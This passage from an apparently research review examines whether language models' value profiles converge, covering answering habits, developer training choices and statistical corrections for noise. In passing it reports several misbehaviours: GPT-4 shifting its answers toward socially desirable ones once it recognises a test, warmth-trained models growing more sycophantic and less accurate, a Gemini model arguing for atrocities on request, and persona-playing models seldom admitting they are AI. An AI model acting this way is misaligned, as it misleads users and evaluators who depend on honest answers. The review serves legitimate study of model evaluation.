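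So models differ in how they respond to content, at least when they rate words. In the task closest to values, models rated how strongly a word relates to morality or rules, and Kriegmair and Wulff found a substantial constant lean in those ratings. But agreeing that "theft" is a moral word is different from judging theft, so this experiment cannot show whether models differ in their moral views.

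### Models that lean toward yes and models that lean toward no

Acquiescence doesn't fit the personality data well, though it is the obvious candidate for the habit because developers train models to be agreeable. Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end. If all the models leaned toward yes equally, that bias would not separate them.

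Other experiments also found no general tendency to agree. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, took questions about legal texts with two neutral answers, such as whether a clause is "valid" or "void", and reworded them as yes/no questions. In English, this raised the number of answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203% in the five models tested. Braun then asked whether the model *disagreed* that the clause was valid, so that "no" now meant agreement. Four of the five models still answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version, so their bias was evidently toward the word "no" rather than toward disagreement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that the direction depends on the model; some strongly favor "yes" and others "no".

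A strong model can in principle resist the pull on these tasks by working out the correct answer, but attitude questions have no correct answer to work out. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, had 47 language models, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, fill in a Lithuanian workplace survey as particular employees, given each employee's age, position and other details. The researchers scored how closely each model's answers resembled those of real employees in their distribution, in the correlations between questions and in three other respects. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than sampling noise, and it did not score higher by that much in any line. Newer models are therefore not answering this questionnaire more like people, though the score combines too many things to isolate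 acquiescence.

An answering habit distorts the grouping of models more when it differs between models than when they all share it. An equal lean toward "yes" would shift all profiles together, but different leans move some profiles closer together and others further apart. If developers train their models differently, these shifts can group models by company.

### What swapping the order removes

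Forced-choice questions deal with simple yes-saying by giving the model no statement to agree with. The model may still favour the label "A" or the option printed first, and *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the label usually matters more than the position. The preferred label also varies between models. If a researcher always labels the traditional option "A" and the modern one "B", a model that favours "A" will look traditional on every question.

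Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders when estimating utilities, which cancels any preference for an option's position but doubles the number of queries. The strongest results for the answering-habits view come from rating scales and from tasks with a fixed order, so they do not apply directly to utilities estimated this way.

How much such swapping achieves on moral questions is the subject of Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Huang gave ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families 20 moral dilemmas, most of which set a greater good against a moral rule. In one version "yes" stands for the greater good, and in the other "no" does. If a model endorses the greater good with probability p₊ in the first and p₋ in the second, then

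stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and pull toward "yes" = p₊ − p₋.

Suppose a model endorses the greater good 30% of the time when that means saying "yes", and 90% of the time when it means saying "no". On a scale from −1 to 1, its stance is 0.2, which is mildly favourable, and its answering habit is −0.6, a strong pull toward "no". A researcher who used only one version of the question would have called the model a firm opponent of the greater good with the first, or a firm supporter with the second.

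Huang also varied which answer came first and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, to find the source of the model's bias. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a total bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the position of the answers. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08, but it had a bias of +0.42 toward the affirmative verdict, whatever its label. Reversing the order of the answers cannot reveal this bias, because every version of an approve-or-oppose question has an affirmative answer. A choice between two outcomes has no affirmative answer, which is an advantage of the format used for fitted utilities.

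Answering habits shifted the model's answers most on dilemmas where it was nearly undecided, and not at all where it clearly favored one option. Habits therefore have little effect on questions that nearly all models answer the same way, and mainly affect close questions, which are often the ones that separate one cluster from another.

Huang's results also count against the strong form of the answering-habits view. The models rated each course of action on scales that differed in length, direction and wording, and a model's ratings of the same dilemma agreed well across these versions. The models then stated their decisions in their own words, and a separate model recorded which side they took. Over 97% of the replies took a side. For the median configuration, stances from free text correlated at 0.87 with those from the ratings, and equally well with the yes/no stances after the pulls had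 cancelled. A model that only had habits would not order the dilemmas the same way in three such different formats. The models largely shared that ordering, though Gemini 3 Flash consistently departed from it.

Twenty well-known dilemmas are a narrow test, and they may have been in the models' training data. But moral questions put to frontier models are better evidence about value profiles than personality items put to mostly small models. The results suggest that a single yes/no format can seriously misstate a model's position, and that balanced questions can recover it.

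### Answers that look good

Balanced questions do not protect against social desirability, the pull toward answers that make a good impression. Someone who wants to appear calm will answer 2 to "I worry" and 4 to "I keep my cool". The formulas above then give a trait of 2 and a bias of zero, the same scores as someone who is calm. Meyer and colleagues point out that their analysis would count desirability as trait, so their bias figures leave it out, and part of the trait they measure may be the wish to make a good impression.

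This habit could explain convergence. Suppose each model's answers combine an idiosyncratic part, unrelated to that of any other model, with d times a list of how desirable each answer looks. Both parts have a variance of 1 across the questions. Two models with the same d then correlate at

d² / (d² + 1).

The correlation is 0.2 when d is 0.5, and it rises to 0.8 when d is 2. The profiles become very similar even though their idiosyncratic parts are as unrelated as before. If d grows with scale, researchers will observe convergence even if the only change in what the models share is a stronger tendency to give pleasing answers.

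In 2024, the evidence supported this view. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality test in batches of different sizes. When GPT-4 saw one question at a time, its scores were mostly near the midpoint. When it saw 20 at once, they moved toward the socially desirable end of all five traits, by 1.2 human standard deviations on average. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized a personality test from just five questions more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 what the test was shifted its scores in a similar way, even with a single question.

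The shift was larger in newer and bigger models. Going from one question to ten moved Llama 2 by 0.18 standard deviations and Llama 3 by 0.98. It moved GPT-3.5 by 0.48 and GPT-4 by 1.06. Reversing all the items cut GPT-4's shift by about half, so yes-saying may have contributed but cannot have been the whole cause. These results help explain why the 56 models in the later study stayed near the midpoint. Those models were given each item alone, the condition in which Salecha and colleagues found the least distortion.

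A defender of shared values can reply that a model which reliably prefers what people approve of in effect values those things. This reply is somewhat convincing if the preference holds everywhere, but much less so if the model's answers change once it recognizes a test, as GPT-4's did.

More recent work gives only partial support to the idea that desirability grows with scale. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, took 406 questions from social surveys such as the World Values Survey and an experiment on risky choice. They had 18 models answer in the role of real respondents and compared the results with what people had said. To measure the difference, they ordered the N answers to each question from least to most benevolent and computed

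bias = Σ (i/N)(Fᵢ − Gᵢ),

where Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the shares of models' and people's answers that fall on option i. On a question with four options, moving a tenth of the answers up by one option produces a bias of 0.025. The average over all models and categories was 0.027. It was higher for questions about presenting oneself well (0.059), where every model leaned the same way, and for aversion to harm (0.066).

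Within the Qwen3 family, this bias was near zero in the model with 0.6 billion parameters and clearly higher in the one with 32 billion. Across models from different developers, it fell slightly as scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, went up, but those scores explained only 16% of the variation. The two findings are compatible if the bias comes from post-training and developers train differently. Li and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at five sizes and found that tuning increased the bias at four of them, most at 32 billion parameters. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the bias in all three families they tested.

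Desirability bias can therefore explain some of the similarity between models, since they lean the same way on certain subjects, and it may have contributed to convergence in the generation that ended with GPT-4o. It is a poor explanation for any further convergence among today's most capable models, because their bias appears to be level or shrinking. The bias is also modest, though Li and colleagues found it was larger in the three models they asked to answer as themselves, which is the usual method in studies of models' values.

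### Matching options by desirability

Swapping the order of two options doesn't correct for a bias toward socially desirable answers, because the same option is more desirable in either position. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tried to remove this bias by pairing statements that look equally good, so that neither choice would make the respondent look better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of 98 personality statements on a scale from 1 to 9. An optimization program then selected 30 pairs in which each statement describes a different trait and the two ratings differ by at most 0.18. The respondent indicates which statement fits better, and by how much.

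Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered twice on behalf of 50 invented people with known personalities, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. The gap between the two sets of scores shows how much impression management a question format allows. The gap was statistically significant in all 45 combinations of model and trait with ordinary rating scales, but in only four with matched pairs. There was no uniform trend with model size.

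The matched format recovered the invented personalities somewhat less well, although most correlations with the true profiles stayed at 0.5 or above. Part of that loss may come from the design, since 60 ratings contain more information than 30 comparisons. The experiment tested faking on instruction, and a model that gives approved answers without being told to may behave differently. Two of the tested models had also supplied the desirability ratings.

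The method is harder to apply to values than to behavior such as talking a lot. How desirable honesty is can hardly be separated from how much someone values it, because valuing something partly means considering it desirable. Matched pairs would still exclude comparisons such as an asteroid impact against a fall in poverty, on which models and people agree anyway, and keep choices such as telling a friend the truth or sparing the friend's feelings. High agreement between models on the remaining pairs would be hard to attribute to a habit of giving socially desirable answers.

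## The view that developers' training choices separate the models

On the third view, the leading developers' models are now about equally capable, so post-training must explain why they still behave differently. If that is right, value profiles should cluster by developer rather than by capability score. *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that four companies were almost level in March 2026 in the Arena ranking, which is based on people's votes between models. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. On the Elo scale, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means winning about 53% of the votes between them. Votes also reward style, so the ranking is only a rough measure of capability.

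*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) presented an early version of the view. Researchers had popular models describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral assessments in these descriptions differed between models from different parts of the world, and also among American models. The researchers concluded that a model's ideology appears to reflect its creators' worldview.

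### Equal reasoning and unequal resistance to false premises

In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 prompts to nine large and nine mid-sized models. Some prompts tested reasoning, for example about gravity in an imaginary universe or the effects of a tariff on microchips. Others tested whether a model corrects a user's mistake. Claude Opus 4.1 scored each reply against a rubric, and the researchers rescaled the scores to a range of 0 to 1.

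Seven of the nine large models got full marks for abstract reasoning, and the other two, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, scored 0.78. Scores varied much more on questions with false premises. One prompt asked for help planning a drone flight over a flat Earth, and another asked how the Eiffel Tower had helped the French army in the Franco-Prussian War, which ended before the tower existed. A model earned two points for correcting the premise at once, one for answering without clearly endorsing it, and none for accepting it. Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 1.00, while Grok 4 scored 0.25. Pei and colleagues conclude that such behaviour is a design choice and does not simply emerge with scale.

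The evidence for this is thin. Claude and Grok are three points apart, out of a maximum of four points across two prompts. Five of the nine models scored 0.75, one point below the maximum, and most of the contrast comes from Grok alone. Claude was also both the judge and one of the two top scorers. In its written summaries, it described Llama's 1.00 as maximum sycophancy (a tendency to agree with users), although on the rubric that score means the opposite.

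The reasoning scores also don't show that the models are equally capable, because seven of the nine got full marks and the test can't rank those seven. But the two weakest reasoners did at least as well on the false premises as most of the others, which suggests that better reasoning alone doesn't make a model resist false premises.

Pei and colleagues also assigned each model a personality type, and 16 of the 18 fell into two types that differ only in whether the model counts as extraverted or introverted. The judge decided this from one reply explaining a technical term, treating a wordy answer with analogies as extraverted and a dense, concise one as introverted. The main personality difference in the sample is therefore largely a difference in verbosity.

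Arena, which ranks models by votes, has published newer results on how often models clearly push back against nonsensical questions. The rates for each developer's best model were 91% for Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6), 78% for Alibaba (Qwen 3.5), 67% for xAI (Grok 4.20), and 48% for both OpenAI (GPT-5.4) and Google (Gemini 3 Pro). These gaps are large for companies whose models win similar numbers of votes. Rates also varied widely within companies. OpenAI's models ranged from 2% to 48%, and most smaller models from any developer stayed below 20%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. The developer seems to matter a great deal among the best models, while size or age seems to matter across the whole range.

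### Moral judgments on one map

A value profile should cover more than how a model corrects a mistake. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis had 21 models from six developers rate the action in each moral scenario from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). Each action violates one moral concern, such as fairness (a student copies a classmate's answers) or loyalty (an employee jokes with competitors about the company's bad year). Americans had rated the same actions in an earlier survey.

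Kirgis then used principal component analysis to map the models along the directions in which they differed most. The horizontal axis mainly reflected loyalty. The vertical axis contrasted sanctity, a concern with purity and disgust, with fairness and liberty. Models from the same developer tended to lie close together, and OpenAI's formed a particularly clear group because they judged disloyalty leniently.

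However, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the sample, was not part of that group. For most developers, the more capable models also moved away from the human baseline in the same direction, toward care, fairness and liberty and away from loyalty and authority. The 21 profiles therefore support both the view that developers' training choices separate the models and the view that capable models move toward shared values.

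The scoring method also varied by developer. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, Kirgis could calculate a score from the probabilities of the possible answers. For the others, Kirgis averaged ten replies. This difference is unlikely to have produced the OpenAI group, because xAI's models ended up elsewhere on the map, near those of Meta and DeepSeek.

Kirgis suggests that models may be lenient about disloyalty because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers reward in post-training. If so, a training choice would explain a difference in profiles, but Kirgis states that the data cannot show at what stage of training the differences arose.

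### Choices between medical values

Medical decisions can test models by making them give up one value for another. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. In one, a doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or let the patient leave. Twelve models, each from a different developer, answered every case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered every case once.

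The researchers labelled each recommendation +1, 0 or −1 according to whether it promotes, does not affect or violates four values: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. If Δᵢᵥ is the difference between the two labels for value v in case i, and pᵢ is the share of answers that choose the first recommendation, then

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = Σ wᵥΔᵢᵥ.

The weights w are chosen to fit the answers as well as possible. A second formula turns them into shares that add up to 1:

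πᵥ = exp(wᵥ/0.262) / Σ exp(wᵤ/0.262).

Each model's value profile consists of four weights. GPT-5.2 put 68% of its weight on beneficence, Claude Opus 4.5 put 53% on nonmaleficence, and DeepSeek Chat put 45% on justice.

The second formula makes differences look large. GPT-5.2's share for beneficence is eleven times its share for autonomy (6%), but the weights differ by only about 0.63. If one recommendation is one step better for beneficence and the other is one step better for autonomy, the model should choose the first about 65% of the time.

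Chandak and colleagues measured each group's diversity by averaging the Jensen–Shannon divergence over every pair of profiles. The divergence is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no overlap. The average was 0.0998 among models and 0.1135 among physicians. The models show no sign of having collapsed into a single set of values, but the difference of −0.014 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.064 to 0.040, so they could be much less diverse than the physicians or somewhat more diverse.

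In the published profiles, autonomy was the top value for 12 of the 25 physicians and none of the 12 models, a difference that the averages hide. The models appear to share a relatively low priority for autonomy, which is possible even if they vary as much among themselves as the physicians do. These rankings are fragile, however, as only six of the 12 models kept the same top value when the researchers recalculated the profiles with labels from a second round of physician review.

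Refusals and answer length can explain little of the difference between the models, because the models declined only nine of 6,000 requests and a program extracted a simple choice from each reply. It is harder to say whether the differences come from the developers, because with only one model per developer, the developer's effect can't be separated from other causes.

Chandak and colleagues later tested a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its divergence from GPT-5.2 was 0.020, a fifth of the average divergence between developers, which seems to support the view. But in the published profiles, GPT-5.2 is even closer to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, with a divergence of about 0.007, and about as close to Zhipu AI's GLM 4.6 as to GPT-5.6 Sol. A dendrogram of these profiles would join GPT-5.2 to another company's model first.

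### Agreement at the extremes and differences in style

In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) studied how models present themselves. They took 144 traits, such as "structured", "playful" and "sycophantic", and told a model to adopt one of two traits in its reply without revealing which it had chosen. Another model then guessed the trait from the reply. They ran 10,256 trials on each of nine models from nine developers and used the results to rank the traits for each model by Elo rating.

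The Spearman correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.763 and ranged from 0.636 (Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini) to 0.906 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1). All nine models favoured traits such as "structured" and "systematic" and placed "foolish" and "sycophantic" near the bottom. They differed most over traits in the middle (see table).

| Average rank of the trait | Average standard deviation of its rank across models |
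|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9.2 |
| 21–50 | 18.5 |
| 51–100 | 22.5 |
| 101–144 | 15.7 |

This pattern is partly arithmetic. A trait can have an average rank near the top only if nearly all models rank it highly, and a trait that some models rank high and others rank low will average out in the middle. But this does not explain which traits end up there. The traits whose rankings varied most between models were mainly matters of style, including "poetic" (36.8), "contemplative" (34.9) and "playful" (31.1).

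A comparison of two OpenAI models complicates the idea that each developer's models have their own character. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which probably share a base model, had a correlation of 0.831, lower than that between GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th place and "patient" rose from 79th to 17th. If the two share a base model, later training must have caused most of these changes. That supports the claim that training choices matter, but it counts against using the developer's name as a stand-in for those choices.

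### Whether a difference in tone is a difference in values

A value determines what someone will give up for the sake of something else, while tone only affects how they express it. Two doctors can recommend the same operation, one playfully and the other dryly. By this standard, a model's preference for "poetic" over "structured" is not yet a value, since the model gives up nothing by choosing it. Most of the differences that Krishna and colleagues found would then leave open whether the models have different values, and the agreement they found would not show that the models share values.

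The objection is that tone and substance may be hard to separate in a language model. People who want to seem warm often soften unpleasant truths, and a model that learns from human text may pick up both habits together. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this by rewriting replies from real conversations in a warmer tone, while trying to preserve the content, and training five models on the results.

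On questions with verifiable answers, the warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The models' general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, apart from a drop in knowledge in the smallest model. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations, accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

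Correcting a sad user's mistake means choosing honesty over comfort, so the warmth training changed how the models resolve a conflict between values. The result is also some of the best evidence that training choices can separate models, because each warm model is compared with its own original and capability stays almost constant. But warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, so the change was selective. The warm rewrites also contained validating language, which may have taught the models to agree with users as well as to sound friendly.

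A difference in tone is therefore a reason to look for a difference in values. Researchers can test for one by giving models choices in which keeping the tone would mean giving up something else. Ibrahim and colleagues did this for warmth, but no one has yet shown the same for "poetic" or "playful".

### Telling the developer from the capability

To test the view properly, researchers would need several models from each developer, and models from different developers with the same capability score. The table compares five samples on these points. It includes the extra OpenAI models that Chandak et al. and Krishna et al. tested separately.

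| Source | Models | Developers | Developers with several models | Examples of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | 18 | 10 | 5 | Qwen2.5 14B, GPT-5 |
| *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* | 21 | 6 | 6 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Chandak and colleagues | 13 | 12 | 1 | Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Krishna and colleagues | 10 | 9 | 1 | Ministral 14B, GPT-5.1 |
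| Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* | 9 | 6 | 3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 |

None of these samples matches models from different developers on an independent capability score. The nine large models that Pei and colleagues tested come closest, but OpenAI is the only developer with two models among them. Krishna and colleagues used smaller models for most developers to save money, so the low correlation between Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini could reflect a difference in capability, developer or both.

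Shao and colleagues gave a sample of models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. The sample contained three pairs of larger and smaller models, each pair from one developer. If the developer determined a model's profile, the models in each pair should have had similar profiles. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the closest pair in the sample, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were also similar. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite were clearly apart, differing on scales such as moral disengagement and opposition to equality. They also differed in how often they failed to give a valid answer after five attempts (17% and 2%), so refusal style may account for some of the distance.

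Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, told 16 open models to act as professionals such as neurosurgeons, then asked how they had acquired their knowledge. Some admitted to being an AI in fewer than 3% of replies, others in as many as 74%. Knowing which model had answered improved the fit of a statistical model by 0.380, compared with 0.012 for the number of parameters. This is evidence against size as the main cause, but it doesn't show how much is due to the developer's choices, because knowing which model answered accounts for every difference between the models, including architecture, data and release date.

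Developer and capability may both matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers if they shared a developer, and also if they were more accurate. With enough models, researchers can estimate such influences separately.

Even a clear difference between developers may not come from training. *RefusalBench*, a May 2026 test of 19 models on biological research questions, found that a model's developer strongly predicted its refusals. Nearly all of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same policy code, which suggests that they came from the service through which users reach the models. A company can change such a service without retraining the model.

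Developers also change their training choices over time. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* tested whether models would argue for atrocities such as mass murder and torture. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to do so in 35% of cases, while its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, complied with almost every request. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed below 10%. A researcher who grouped these models by their answers would find a wide gap between Google's models and those of its two competitors, and another between the two generations of Google's models.

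## Does convergence survive correction for noise and chance agreement?

Small models answer forced choices erratically. If all models had much the same preferences and only the strong ones expressed them consistently, researchers would still observe utility convergence.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Statisticians have a standard formula for attenuation, which Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, trace to work by Charles Spearman in 1904. For two models A and B,

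observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

If the true correlation is 0.9 for every pair of models, two weak models with reliabilities of 0.3 will have a measured correlation of 0.27, and two strong models with reliabilities of 0.9 will have one of 0.81. The strong pair's measured correlation is three times as high, although the values are equally similar in both pairs. This calculation assumes that the noise averages to zero for every item and that the two models' errors are independent.

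The correlation between two noisy measures is limited to the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is how well a measure correlates with itself when repeated. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which compares how small language models represent truth internally, gives the example of two measures with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90. They cannot correlate above about 0.85 even if they capture the same thing. Dividing the observed correlation by this limit estimates what it would be without noise.

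Researchers can estimate a model's reliability by splitting its answers into two random halves, scoring each half and correlating the results. Because half the data is noisier than all of it, they convert the correlation between halves, h, to 2h/(1 + h), which turns 0.6 into 0.75. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies this method to eight language models. The researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and recorded which questions each model then answered differently. These records hardly correlated between models, and noise could not explain why. On MMLU-Pro, each model's record had a reliability of at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as at least 0.22.

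No one appears to have published the same correction for fitted utilities, or for any other value profiles compared across models. Mazeika and colleagues report convergence as raw similarities. They did check the stability of the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, left the fitted means almost the same (correlations above 0.99), and typing errors, rephrased questions and new option labels also made little difference. But a correction would hardly change the figures for models this stable. The reliabilities of the weakest models in the sample matter most. The researchers could make a first estimate of these without new queries, by fitting one set of utilities to ten of the 20 answers to each pair and another set to the remaining ten.

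Such a split would catch only part of the noise, because a model can answer one prompt the same way every time but change its answer when the wording changes. Contreras had 25 models describe their own habits, and their results correlated at 0.965 or higher from one run to the next. Li and Ni varied the instructions and the order of the answer options on benchmark questions. Their estimates of how difficult each question was for a model had a reliability of at most 0.65 when based on a single combination of instructions and order. A fair estimate for value profiles would also need several wordings.

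Repeat measurements would also help to interpret the scattered profiles of less capable models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the scatter to limited capability and shallower post-training, which they think prevent a stable core of values from forming, and they warn against reading it as diversity. Noise would produce the same scatter. A weak model's unusual position is real if the model returns to it under new wordings, but if the position changes each time, the scatter is weak evidence about the model's values.

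The correction is least dependable for models with unreliable scores, where it is most needed. Li and Ni tried it on two measures of how difficult images are for a neural network, in 100 classes of about 500 images each. In 70 classes the corrected correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude, which is impossible for a real correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. An observed correlation of 0.05 becomes 0.5 if both reliabilities are estimated at 0.10, and 1.25 if both are estimated at 0.04.

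Li and Ni correct for noise only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and they divide by the upper end of each confidence interval to avoid overcorrecting. In simulations with 500 items, the number of outcomes in the utility experiments, this cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. Some small models may fail the significance test, and there is then no way to tell how similar their values are to those of other models.

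### Position bias that looks like indifference

Swapping the order of the options can hide the fact that a model is ignoring them. A model that always answers "A" gets equal utilities for all options, so it seems indifferent between receiving a kayak and an asteroid impact, although its answers depend on neither. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, compare such a model to a student who marks the first option on every question. If an examiner swaps the options on half the papers, the student's answers will look perfectly balanced.

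A partial bias has a similar effect. It pulls every choice toward 50%, which shrinks the differences between utilities. This alone wouldn't change a correlation, which doesn't depend on scale, but the noise may not shrink in proportion. If the true utilities have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the reliability is 0.8. If the bias cuts the differences to a quarter of their size, the true variance falls to 0.0625, and with the same noise the reliability is only 0.2.

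Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as expressing indifference, and GPT-4o's choices between money and a car fit that interpretation. Won and colleagues found cases that don't fit it. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, 40 times each, and counted a dilemma as "locked" if the model mostly gave the same letter in both option orders. They also calculated how far the model's choices were from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 1.

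Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 of the 18 dilemmas through Anthropic's subscription client, seven through the API, and four through the API with reasoning turned on. Its distance from an even split in these three setups was 0.34, 0.66 and 0.64. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 18 locked dilemmas to four, and its distance rose from 0.06 to 0.63. An indifferent model that picked letters at random would look locked on about six. Won and colleagues do not regard the answers given with reasoning as the models' true values. But a model that takes a clear side in another setup was probably not expressing indifference before.

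Position bias tends to be larger in weaker models, which would lower their reliability and add to the appearance of convergence. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures this bias in models that judge which of two answers is better. The share of wins for the first answer differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. But capability is not the only influence. In the experiment with the 18 dilemmas, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 was locked on only one, while the larger Opus was locked on 11 with the same client.

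Some differences between models remain after allowing for this bias. A locked model is at 50%, so it cannot clearly choose the opposite side of a dilemma from another model. Won and colleagues calculated that such opposite choices accounted for between 73% and 88% of the distance between Grok 3 and each of five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The margins of error are wide because there were only eighteen dilemmas, but this disagreement between models from different developers is hard to attribute to position bias.

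### Whether probes answer the objection

When *Utility Engineering* appeared, a sceptic in an online discussion proposed the noise explanation, suggesting that even small models may imitate an assistant character's preferences from the start and that the questions may simply work better on large models. A defender replied that the linear probes refute this, because they use the network's internal activity rather than its answers and also predicted utilities better in larger models.

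The sceptic pointed out that a larger network offers more possible probes. The probes would show something specific about preferences only if they improved faster with size for utilities than for other subjects. The defender saw no reason to expect that, since larger networks represent most things better. But if probes improve with size whatever the subject, their improvement on utilities is poor evidence that preferences emerge with scale.

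The probes also depend on the answers they are supposed to bypass, because Mazeika and colleagues trained and tested each one on the model's own choices. They also reported the accuracy of the best layer, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from.

A better test would be to train a probe on a small model's internal activity to predict a large model's utilities, which are much less noisy than the small model's own. If the probe succeeded, the small model would at least contain the distinctions needed for the shared ranking.

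### A pattern that noise alone does not produce

If the noise explanation is right, a weak model should resemble a strong model more than it resembles another weak one. In the worked example, a weak model with a reliability of 0.3 and a strong one with a reliability of 0.9 should show a correlation of 0.9 × √(0.3 × 0.9) = 0.47, compared with 0.27 for two weak models and 0.81 for two strong ones. Researchers can check this without knowing any reliabilities, because if the true correlation is the same for all pairs, the correlation for mixed pairs should be the geometric mean of the correlations for weak pairs and strong pairs, √(0.27 × 0.81) = 0.47.

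Wang and colleagues found a different pattern in the choices between job tasks, where weaker models tended to agree more with each other than with stronger models. Independent noise cannot produce this pattern, and position bias is an unlikely cause because the fitted scores exclude it. Weaker models must share some repeatable tendency that stronger models lack.

Weak models may share a shortcut, such as picking the task with the more familiar vocabulary, rather than a value, and a shortcut they use consistently counts as reliable. The evidence is also slight, because Wang and colleagues describe a tendency in correlations over nine job sectors and do not report a formal test. If the pattern holds, noise does not fully explain the results on these tasks, but the models may form two groups that each agree internally rather than converge gradually.

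### Agreement by chance

Noise makes weak models look less alike than they are. When researchers count matching answers instead of correlating scores, strong models can also look more alike than they are, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which earlier researchers devised to compare image classifiers with people. It counts the questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and compares that share with the share expected from two independent models with accuracies a and b:

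expected = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

On questions with two possible answers, two independent models agree 52% of the time if both are 60% accurate, and 82% of the time if both are 90% accurate. If the weaker pair agrees on 76% of questions and the stronger pair on 91%, κ is 0.5 for both, because each pair's agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. The apparent convergence in the raw figures disappears after correcting for chance.

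Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident the models are. Goel and colleagues corrected both faults in a measure they call CAPA. It defines observed agreement as the probability that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For questions with m options, the expected agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1),

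where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The formula for κ stays the same.

The study applied CAPA to 130 models on two hard multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. It divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, so capable models make more similar mistakes than their accuracy alone would predict. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training contributes to it.

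This correction accounts for chance agreement but not for noise. A weak model that guesses will make scattered mistakes that do not match those of any other model. CAPA is also sensitive to confidence. Suppose two models give identical probabilities on every four-option question, and their most probable option is right half the time. Their CAPA is 0.20 if they put 60% on that option and split the rest evenly, but 1 if they put 100% on it. Part of the observed rise could therefore come from growing confidence, although Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures of similarity.

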